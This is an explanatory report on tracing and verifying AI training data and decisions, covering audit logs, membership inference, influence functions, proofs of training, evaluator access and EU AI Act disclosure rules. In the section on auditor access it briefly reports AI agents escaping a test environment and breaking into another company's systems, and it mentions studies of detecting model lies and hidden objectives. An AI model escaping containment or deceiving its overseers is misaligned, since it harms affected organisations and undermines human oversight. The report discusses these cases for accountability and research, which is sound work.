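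In one refused loan, for example, a language model might extract the applicant's income from her payslip. A scoring model then uses this figure, and an employee reviews the refusal. The applicant tries three other lenders, whose enquiries appear in her credit history and may lower her score with a fifth lender. If the language model misread the payslip, the scoring model's log will contain a correct calculation based on a wrong income. Only a record of the extraction would expose the mistake, and the first lender's own records would not show all the later effects.

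Developers can collect lineage information in two ways. They can program an application to record certain events, which keeps the log short but misses anything they did not anticipate. Or they can have the operating system or cloud platform record every movement of data, which misses less but can produce too much material to manage. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need both.

They also suggest using the records while a system is running. For example, the lender's software could check where an application came from and leave it unscored if the model had been trained on data from a very different group of borrowers. It could also reject data that had passed an expiry date. These checks would prevent some of the decisions that investigators would otherwise have to trace.

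Applications built on language models can get worse without any visible fault, so they need especially detailed logs. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an assistant that looks up documents before it answers. Within two weeks, its operators rebuild the document index, tighten a safety filter and edit the standing instructions. The answers get worse, but the dashboards still show normal speed and few errors. To find the cause, the operators would need to know which index, filter and instructions were used for each answer. Cesarano and Monperrus find that mainstream software for running models does not record this.

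Ojewale and colleagues combine technical events and human decisions in an audit trail, a chronological record in which later changes are detectable. Often, each entry in such a record includes the hash of the previous entry, so that editing or deleting one breaks the chain of hashes. The trail includes approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them. If the lender's head of credit risk had released model 2.1 before the fairness tests were finished, the exception would appear beside the deployment, with her name and any conditions she had set. The researchers have published software that adds such a trail to existing projects, and present it as a way to prepare for record-keeping duties such as those in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act.

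One of their examples shows why the log should also cover what people do with a system's output. A hospital group gives its doctors an assistant that drafts notes and follow-up plans. Months later, staff notice that some patients with abnormal test results waited too long for further care. Investigators need to know which version of the assistant wrote the drafts and how often doctors accepted them with hardly any changes. If the doctors almost never edited the drafts, the hospital's claim that they checked every one would be hard to believe.

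Keeping lineage records and logs can create privacy and legal risks. The log that let the lender find 540 people also holds financial details of everyone else who applied, and data protection law limits how long the lender may store them. Singh and colleagues note that provenance records can be sensitive, and leave open how long organisations should keep them. Companies may also hesitate to create evidence that could be used to hold them liable, although the same evidence could clear them.

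Detailed records are hard to read, too. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype chatbot that answers questions about a machine-learning result from its provenance record. In a small test, the chatbot scored between 4.2 and 5 out of 5 for accuracy. But language models acted as the users and gave the scores, so the test provides little evidence about whether a loan applicant or a judge would understand the answers.

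### How far outsiders could trace X's recommendations

Everyone in these examples has access to the company's own files. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far outsiders can get with published code by examining the recommendation system of X (formerly Twitter), which released much of its code in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Such audits are rare; a review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code directly, and it concerned news apps.

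The release contains about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer started at the code that assembles a user's "For You" timeline and worked backwards, as the lender's staff might work backwards from a refusal. They looked for the code that produced each piece of information affecting the timeline, stopping when they had a full explanation or reached something that X had not published. They used Claude models to help trace references through the code and checked the findings themselves. They cite only one archived version of the code, identified by its Git fingerprint, so other researchers can repeat the work.

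They sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The rule and its values | Posts older than 48 hours are removed before ranking |
| II | The rule, but not the values X uses | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III | That the code calls another service, but not how the service works | Labels from Grok, X's language model |
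| IV | Only a name | The table that lists "evergreen" content |

One example is a reply by a paying subscriber that might be shown to a viewer who does not follow the author. The code retrieves posts like this from about 35 sources and discards any that are too old or that the viewer has already seen. An external model called Navi then estimates 15 probabilities, such as the chance that the viewer will like or repost the reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. With the published settings, it then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the original total.

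This account looks fairly complete except for the weights. The code contains 30 weights, all set to zero. These would give every post a base score of zero, so X must set the real values somewhere else. An outsider can see that the system predicts likes, replies and screenshots, but can't tell which of these X rewards.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 such dead ends, where code in use depends on a model, service, list or setting that is missing from the release. Several involve Grok, which can label posts as spam, violent or low quality. Filters can then remove some of the labelled posts, but the code does not define the labels. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and the researchers found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They did find code that can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and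 neutral posts each viewer received, though this logging is off by default.

The code's history was more informative about paid accounts. In 2023 the system multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue tick by four for their followers and by two for other viewers. By 2025 X had removed these multipliers or left them in code that no longer ran. The ranking model still receives the author's verification status, but the release does not show how much that affects the ranking.

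Bekavac and Mayer found 36 settings that the release used but never defined, which looked like further dead ends. All of them belonged to parts of the 2023 system that the 2025 version no longer used. If the researchers had not checked which code was still connected to the timeline, they would have reported on mechanisms that X had already abandoned.

The audit cannot show what X's servers do, because outsiders cannot confirm that they run the published code. X made only two substantial updates to that code after its first release, although X's chief executive had said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The audit does not cover the rewritten system that X published in a separate repository in January 2026.

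Its most practical result is that outsiders now know exactly what data to request. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request unpublished data from very large platforms, so they could ask for the 30 weights, or for the scores of matched posts with the author's verification status switched on and off. Even with Grok's model and instructions, they might not be able to reproduce its labels, because Grok could label the same post differently the second time. X stores the first label Grok gives each post and keeps using it, so an auditor who wants to know why a post disappeared would have to ask for that stored label.

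## Checking whether records of training are true

Bekavac and Mayer could not confirm that X's servers run the code that X published. Customers who receive a description of how a company trained a model have a similar difficulty, because the company wrote the description itself. Suppose the lender's vendor states that it trained its scoring model only on 2.4 million loans from three named credit bureaus. Cryptography can show who made this statement and whether anybody has changed it since, but finding out whether it is true is much harder.

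### What a signature proves

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact such as a dataset or a model. The vendor keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign the statement, software combines the private key with a hash of the statement to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the statement. If someone later changes "2.4 million" to "2.5 million", the check fails. If the check succeeds, the lender can be confident that somebody holding the vendor's private key signed exactly these words.

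The check would still succeed if the vendor had also used a fourth bureau's data without permission. Verification software never examines the training run, so a signature can be valid even when the signed statement is false or leaves out something important. Adding the model's hash doesn't help because, as Cesarano and Monperrus note, a matching hash doesn't show whether the described procedure produced the file.

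A signature is still useful because it commits the vendor to a claim. If a former employee later produces evidence of the fourth bureau's data, the vendor cannot deny making the statement or claim it was worded differently. The signature's usefulness depends on how precise the statement is. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers could in theory make verifiable attestations about their data, but typically put general claims in model cards that nobody could verify. Signing the phrase "publicly available and licensed data" would not make it any easier to test, whereas someone who can see the training files can test a signed list of their hashes.

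### Testing whether a model has seen a text

People without access to the files can test the model instead. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It works because, as *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains, models often assign higher confidence to text they trained on than to text they have never seen. For a text of T tokens, the usual measure is the loss

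L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to token xₜ after reading the tokens before it, and the sum runs over the whole text. A low loss means that the model found the text easy to predict. The simplest test flags every text whose loss falls below some threshold. Clichés and nursery rhymes have a low loss in almost any model, so better tests also compare the loss with what a second model gives the same text.

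A test like this can be much less informative than its error rates suggest. Suppose an authors' society tests a list of 100,000 works, of which a developer used 1,000. The test catches 20% of the works the developer used and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 200 works correctly and 990 wrongly, so only about 17% of its flags are right.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

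πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of candidates that the developer used (the base rate), t is the share of those that the test catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. Small changes in f matter a great deal when π is low.

| Works used, out of 100,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 200 | 990 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 99 | 67% |
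| 50,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The first and last rows use the same test, and its flags are far more reliable in the last row only because the developer used half the works. In a real dispute, the society is trying to find out π, which nobody outside the company knows.

An author whose book the test did not flag learns almost nothing. In the original example, the test did not flag 98,810 works, and the developer used 800 of them. The chance that the developer used a particular unflagged book is therefore about 0.8%, compared with 1% before the test.

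A copyright holder can learn more by testing a whole collection than by testing a single work. Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 of its articles with a test that has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the developer used none of them, the test should flag about 100, and chance alone would almost never produce 300. If the test does flag 300, the best estimate is that the developer used about 1,050 of the articles, although the newspaper still can't tell which ones. This estimate depends on the 1% rate being correct. If other websites often quote the newspaper, the model may find its articles easy to predict without having trained on them. The real false-alarm rate could then be 3%, which would produce about 300 flags even if the developer used none of the articles. To measure the rate, the newspaper would need similar articles that the developer certainly did not use, such as unpublished drafts.

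Researchers have had the same trouble finding suitable comparison texts. Many early studies tried their tests on older texts that a model had trained on and newer ones that it had not, and reported good results. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods could do better than these tests on such collections without looking at the model, for instance by checking the dates in a text, because the tests had partly measured how old a text was.

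Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, propose a cleaner comparison, using models whose developers publish both the training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. A checkpoint saved halfway through has been trained on the first half of the data but not the second. Both halves come from the same mixture, so a test cannot tell them apart by age or style. The researchers used this method to evaluate about six published tests on two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is another benchmark designed to control for confounding differences like these. A position paper from November 2026, *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, argues that the field should abandon its usual way of scoring the tests.

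The tests have done poorly on large language models under fair conditions. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that in most settings they barely beat guessing. *Pop Quiz Attack* gives two reasons the signal is hard to isolate: the enormous size of the training data and the overlap between texts inside and outside it. A text used once in training, among billions of others, has little effect on the model, and a news story left out of the training data may closely resemble ten that were included. The tests work better on texts that a model was trained on many times, and on models that a company has fine-tuned on a small dataset of its own.

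These results come from models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Nobody outside the companies can measure error rates on those larger models, because only the developer knows which texts it used. An authors' society that tested a closed model therefore could not reliably calculate how many of the texts flagged as training data were flagged correctly.

### Tracing an output to its sources

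Complaints about an AI system often start with something it wrote. Suppose the lender's chatbot falsely tells an applicant that a refused application stays on her credit file for seven years, and she wants to know where the claim came from.

Someone checking a developer's records can search the training data if the developer has published it. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, which searches several trillion tokens of that text within seconds. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the longer and more unusual ones, since a phrase like "on the other hand" would match millions of documents, and shows the user the documents that contain them.

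Suppose the search finds the chatbot's sentence in an old forum post. If the published corpus is the one the developer used, the match proves that the post was in the training data, which no membership test could show as firmly. But it does not prove that the model answered "seven years" because of the post. The same claim may appear in a thousand other documents in different words, so deleting this one might not have changed the answer. The model could also have combined common phrases that happen to match the post. The institute warns users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer.

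Searching the training data for a claim's exact wording will miss the real source if the model learned the claim from a paraphrase or a website in another language, so finding no match does not rule out the training data.

Influence functions address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's output would have changed if one example had been missing from the training data, without training the model again. Statisticians developed them decades ago, and Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. For a model trained on n examples, the estimate is

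Δ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where Δ is the change in the model's loss on an output t after someone removes the training example z. The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on z would respond to a small change in each of the model's weights, and ∇L(t) does the same for t. H, called the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. If Δ is positive, the example helped the model produce the output.

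For example, suppose the lender's model has a single weight and predicts that every borrower will pay 50 days late, the average of 100 past borrowers, one of whom paid 149 days late. A new borrower pays 40 days late. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the prediction minus the true value, which is 10 for the new borrower and −99 for the very late one, and H is 1. The formula gives (1/100) × 10 × (−99) = −9.9, so removing the very late borrower should lower the loss by 9.9. Here the lender can easily check the estimate by recalculating the average without that borrower. The average falls to 49, and the loss falls from 50 to 40.5, a drop of 9.5. The estimate is slightly off because the formula treats the removal as a very small change.

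The influence-function formula is much less dependable for a large network. It assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss function, but developers usually stop training a large network before then. The formula also uses a matrix, H, which would have a billion times a billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so software has to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influential documents were sometimes in a different language from the output, so a search for exact wording would have missed them.

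Even an accurate score measures only the effect of removing one example at a time. If 500 forum posts repeat the seven-year claim, removing any single post would change almost nothing, so each gets a low score even though together they caused the error. A document with a high score may be only the strongest of many weak influences. To establish cause, the developer would have to retrain the model without the suspected documents and check whether the false claim disappeared, repeating this several times because training is partly random. This is practical for a small scoring model, but for a large language model it would usually cost far more than the complaint is worth.

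Both methods also rely on an accurate list of the training data. If the developer published an incomplete corpus, a search would miss the omitted documents, and an influence calculation would attribute influence only to the published ones.

### Asking developers to prove what they trained on

A developer that wants to show its training records are true can give a checker much more than the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any procedure for checking such records a proof of training data. The developer hands over a transcript that contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. A sound procedure would almost always accept an honest transcript and reject a false one.

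To verify a training transcript, Choi and colleagues run low-compute checks on all of it and repeat only small parts of the training. They don't repeat the whole run because a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined, and rounding differences between runs would keep the weights from matching exactly.

One of the cheap checks uses the same effect as membership inference, but at the moment when it is strongest. The researchers found that a model remembers a text best just after training on it and then gradually forgets. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define the memorisation score

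M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out texts) − (loss on d)

where the held-out texts are ones that the developer kept out of training. To take invented numbers, suppose the average held-out loss is 3.2. Before the model trains on a document, its loss on the document is also 3.2, so the score is zero. At the next checkpoint the loss on the document is 3.0 and the score has jumped to 0.2. Much later it may be down to 0.05. If the transcript says that the model trained on the document between two checkpoints and the score does not jump there, the checker has a reason to look more closely.

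The checker can also use the jumps to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer could have skipped. The checker first finds the level below which 10% of the held-out texts' jumps fall. If the developer had skipped all the claimed documents in a stretch of training, about 10% of their jumps should fall below that level too. If only 1% do, the developer can have skipped at most about a tenth of the claimed documents.

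When something looks wrong, the checker can repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the resulting weights with the developer's. They should be close, though hardware can cause small differences. The procedure also requires the developer to compute the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single document would produce a completely different order, so the checkpoints should fit only the dataset the developer trained on.

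Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also on published Pythia checkpoints with up to 1 billion parameters. By examining only 1% of the data, they could distinguish an accurately reported stretch of training from one that omitted 5% of the claimed documents. They estimate that the new checks would use 1.3% as much computing power as the original run. For a $100 million run, that would cost about $1.3 million, plus the cost of repeating suspicious parts.

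The method is weakest at finding small amounts of undeclared data, which is what rights holders would most want it to do. A checker can test the documents on the list but cannot test for documents it does not know about. Repeating part of the training can reveal large amounts of undeclared data, but the researchers state that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations, which may involve a single book. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the data must be fixed before training begins. Companies now use reinforcement learning for a large part of the training of reasoning models. The checker also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's data, code and weights, which few companies would show to anyone they did not trust completely. Choi and colleagues describe their work as an opening proposal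 and offer no mathematical guarantee.

Three years later, Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, dealt with some of these problems by creating the evidence during training. A program runs beside the training software and writes a signed entry for every update to the model. Each entry contains compact fingerprints of the weights before the update, the data, and the weights after it. The program also picks some updates at random, replays them, and checks that the declared procedure really gives the recorded result. If it replays a share q of the updates and k of them do not match the record, the chance of catching at least one is

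1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

When q is 1%, this probability is about 63% for 100 false entries and 95% for 300. Data that made a real difference to a model would normally affect many updates. In the experiments, the system replayed 1% of updates and caught harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time. It detected both additions and omissions, whereas the statistical test by Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions.

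Keeping the record slowed the training of a model with 2.02 billion parameters by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. A checker can verify the finished record on an ordinary processor and check whether it includes a particular piece of text, without learning how the developer trained the model. A newspaper could use this to look for a specific article, but the search relies on fingerprints of the text, so it could miss an edited copy.

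Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can neither alter nor imitate the component that signs the entries, even though it runs on the developer's own computers. They describe this as an engineering trade-off, since stronger cryptographic protection would make the system slower. The largest model in their experiments has roughly two billion parameters, so nobody yet knows how much overhead the system would add for a model with two trillion.

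Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove that a calculation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs, so nobody would have to trust the developer's computers or trust the checker to keep the data confidential. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ZkAudit in which a developer first commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the committed data and receive provably correct answers without seeing the data. Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

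The lender's scoring model might be small enough for a proof of how it was trained. The survey mentions Confidential-PROFITT, which lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under a given fairness rule while keeping both the tree and the data secret. A vendor could use such a proof to satisfy a bank or a regulator without disclosing its product.

A proof of training does not show that the data were accurate or lawful. If a debt-collection agency swaps two codes in its file, a vendor can still prove that it trained on that file, errors included. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which develops proofs for adjusting an existing model, calls the verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the *data*". It suggests that provenance records should establish which datasets a developer was allowed to use, and that proofs should establish which of them it used.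 Someone still has to check the contracts behind those records and confirm with the credit bureau that the data are correct.

### What auditors need to see

Most of these checks require access that the developer must grant. Developers resist granting it because they fear for their trade secrets, and auditors usually ask for as much as they can get. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from seeing more of a model's internal activity, asking it more questions, and having more computing power. They simulated the auditor by training small neural networks of different sizes to carry out three kinds of audit.

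| Audit question | Models | Gain from seeing more of the model | Gain from more questions or replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Average error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger auditing networks |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Score rose up to about 100 questions per model |
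| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Score rose by 0.13 with one internal layer, and little after that | Score rose by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

The scores in the last two rows are the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.50 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

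To measure how differently a model treats two groups, an auditor mainly needs enough of the model's outputs, because the measure is the difference between the average outputs for each group. Access to the model's inner workings adds little. A regulator could compare a lender's approval rates for men and women without seeing the model's weights, if the lender allowed enough test applications.

That test depends on the lender returning the model's real answers. The simulated auditors who saw only yes-or-no decisions could not tell an honest answer from one the model had given to a different input, however many questions they asked. They needed to see inside the model to do better than chance. A regulator that tests a lender's model through the lender's own website has the same weakness, and would be better off running the model itself.

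In lie detection, auditors could partly make up for missing access with more data. With 3,000 of a model's replies and no view of its internal layers, they scored 0.90. With access to one layer, they scored 0.92 using 100 replies and 0.98 using 3,000. But the auditing networks were trained on only one kind of lie, told by models instructed to deceive. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on other kinds.

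Goyal and colleagues did not test access to training data, internal documents or logs, though they say others could extend their method to these. They cite an earlier exercise in which researchers hid an objective in a model and asked teams to find it. A team that had the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only send the model questions failed. One exercise cannot show how much of the success came from the training data.

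Real investigations have had less access than the simulated ones. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

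Since September 2026, leading companies have promised to let evaluators work inside their organisations with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company prefers this to publishing everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, including details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving this access to METR. Under such an arrangement, people outside the company who want to know whether its training records are true depend on what the evaluator is allowed to tell them.

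That was already in dispute. Two days earlier, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company regards as a trade secret, which leads to arguments and deletions. Details of training data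 could easily fall into that overlap.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that newer firms need its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually deletes confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers if the deletions were substantial. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

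AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have full editorial control, that their level of access be disclosed, and that no payment depend on their findings. Readers need to know the level of access because a report of "no undeclared data" is much stronger evidence from an evaluator who searched the training files than from one who read a summary of them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take specific safety claims by a developer and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo designed this approach for the risk that models covertly work against their developers, but an evaluator could also use it to check a signed statement about training data.

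Progress depends on what each company agrees to. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a first phase of this work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

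## Laws that require disclosure of training data and development

Outside evaluators see only what an AI company agrees to show them, but two laws now require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires several sets of records, each for a different reader. California's AB 2013 requires a public summary of the data used to develop generative AI systems.

### Who gets which record under the AI Act

The Act treats the lender's scoring model as a high-risk system and the language model behind its chatbot as a general-purpose model, so different duties apply to each.

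| Record | Who must produce it | Who can see it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file (Article 11, Annex IV) | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, on request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Logs (Article 12) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Those companies, and authorities on request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Technical file (Article 53, Annex XI) | Providers of general-purpose models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 2 August 2025 |
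| Information for integrators (Article 53, Annex XII) | Providers of general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own products | 2 August 2025 |
| Training-content summary (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | Everyone | 2 August 2025 |

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, set the two later dates. The first applies to the uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, and the second to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as toys. The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

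The technical file for a high-risk system comes closest to what an investigator would want. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, the provider must state what it designed the system to optimise and which trade-offs it made, and include datasheets on the training data and their provenance. The lender's vendor would also have to explain how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data. A regulator could learn from the file that the data left out everyone the lender had turned away. Only authorities can demand the file, so the rejected applicants could not use it to find this out. Article 86 entitles them to an explanation of the decision instead.

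Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. A lender must therefore decide for itself whether to log the model version and cut-off for each application. The Act requires companies to keep logs for only six months, although financial regulation and data protection law can change that period. The lender learned about its mislabelled file only after a year, so with six months of logs it could not have identified many of the decisions it needed to check.

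Providers of general-purpose models must give the AI Office a technical file on training, testing and evaluation. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing, also lists computing resources, training time and energy consumption. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits, including the type and provenance of the training data. The lender's chatbot vendor should therefore be able to see one step further up its supply chain. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless their models are among the most powerful, but they must still publish a summary.

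### The form for the public summary

Providers write the training-content summary on a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. The summary covers every stage of training, but not documents that a finished model retrieves while answering a question.

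| Section of the form | What the provider must state |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | The provider and model, one of three size bands for each type of data, the latest collection date, and the languages |
| 2.1 Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it, with a general description of the others |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from copyright holders, but not from whom; the names of other private datasets only if the public already knows them |
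| 2.3 Scraped data | The names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically), the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| 2.4 User data | Whether it used people's interactions with the model or with its other services, and which services |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description of anything else, such as examples written by paid contractors |
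| 3. Processing | How it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The thresholds exclude a lot of data. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type that the provider used. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 pirated books with 120,000 tokens each would contain only 24 billion, so the provider would not have to name it, even though the summary should help the writers of those books.

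For scraped websites, small companies can list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist with a small website is unlikely to find it on such a list. She can ask the provider whether it scraped the site, but the Commission only recommends that providers answer.

The size bands also reveal little. For text, the highest band starts at 10 trillion tokens. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that this band includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters. Maynard, who collects the summaries in a database, also notes that providers report whether they used a type of source but not how much of their data came from it. A company that licensed nearly all its data gives the same answer as one that licensed a single archive.

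The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. It asks for the least detail about licensed data, reasoning that copyright holders already know about their own contracts. Open Future, an advocacy group that had proposed its own version of the form, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission accepted broad ranges instead of exact figures for the data's size and composition. Exact figures would help researchers who study what a model learned from, but would be less useful to a novelist who needs to know whether a particular source was in the data.

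A provider that fails to publish an adequate summary risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether the provider filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the provider trained on particular works, so someone else will probably have to discover any source the provider leaves out.

### From five summaries to eighty

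Blankvoort and colleagues, researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, carried out the January 2026 search that found only five summaries as part of an assessment. They first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They graded the five summaries on up to 242 metrics, each worth zero, half or one mark, and gave more weight to important questions. Each summary received a transparency score for whether its information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score for whether people can obtain and understand that information.

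| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft did not label its document as a summary under the Act. The company does not have to publish one until 2027 because Phi-4 came out before August 2025. Microsoft answered the form's question about public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

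As with the transparency index, a high score does not mean that the answers are true. The scoring also favours providers that use few types of data, because they have fewer chances to lose marks. Bria reported training only on licensed data, which the form barely covers, and it got full marks for scraped data and user data. Even so, the good results from small organisations make it hard for large ones to argue that the form is too difficult.

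Large providers began publishing summaries of their training data as enforcement approached. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect and more than seven months after OpenAI released the model. The EU AI Act requires providers to publish a summary by the day they put a new model on the market.

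The Trinity researchers updated their count on 7 August in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's later list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, contains 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. All six companies that had published no summaries as of January now have at least one, as do Amazon and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

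| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
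| Midjourney | Image and video models | D | D+ |

The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. Google made 14 of them. Four are Granite models from IBM, which came first in the transparency index, so a company can be very open by one standard and still miss a legal requirement. The list is preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist, because there is no official register and the lab found several summaries almost by accident, on pages that the companies' model documentation did not mention.

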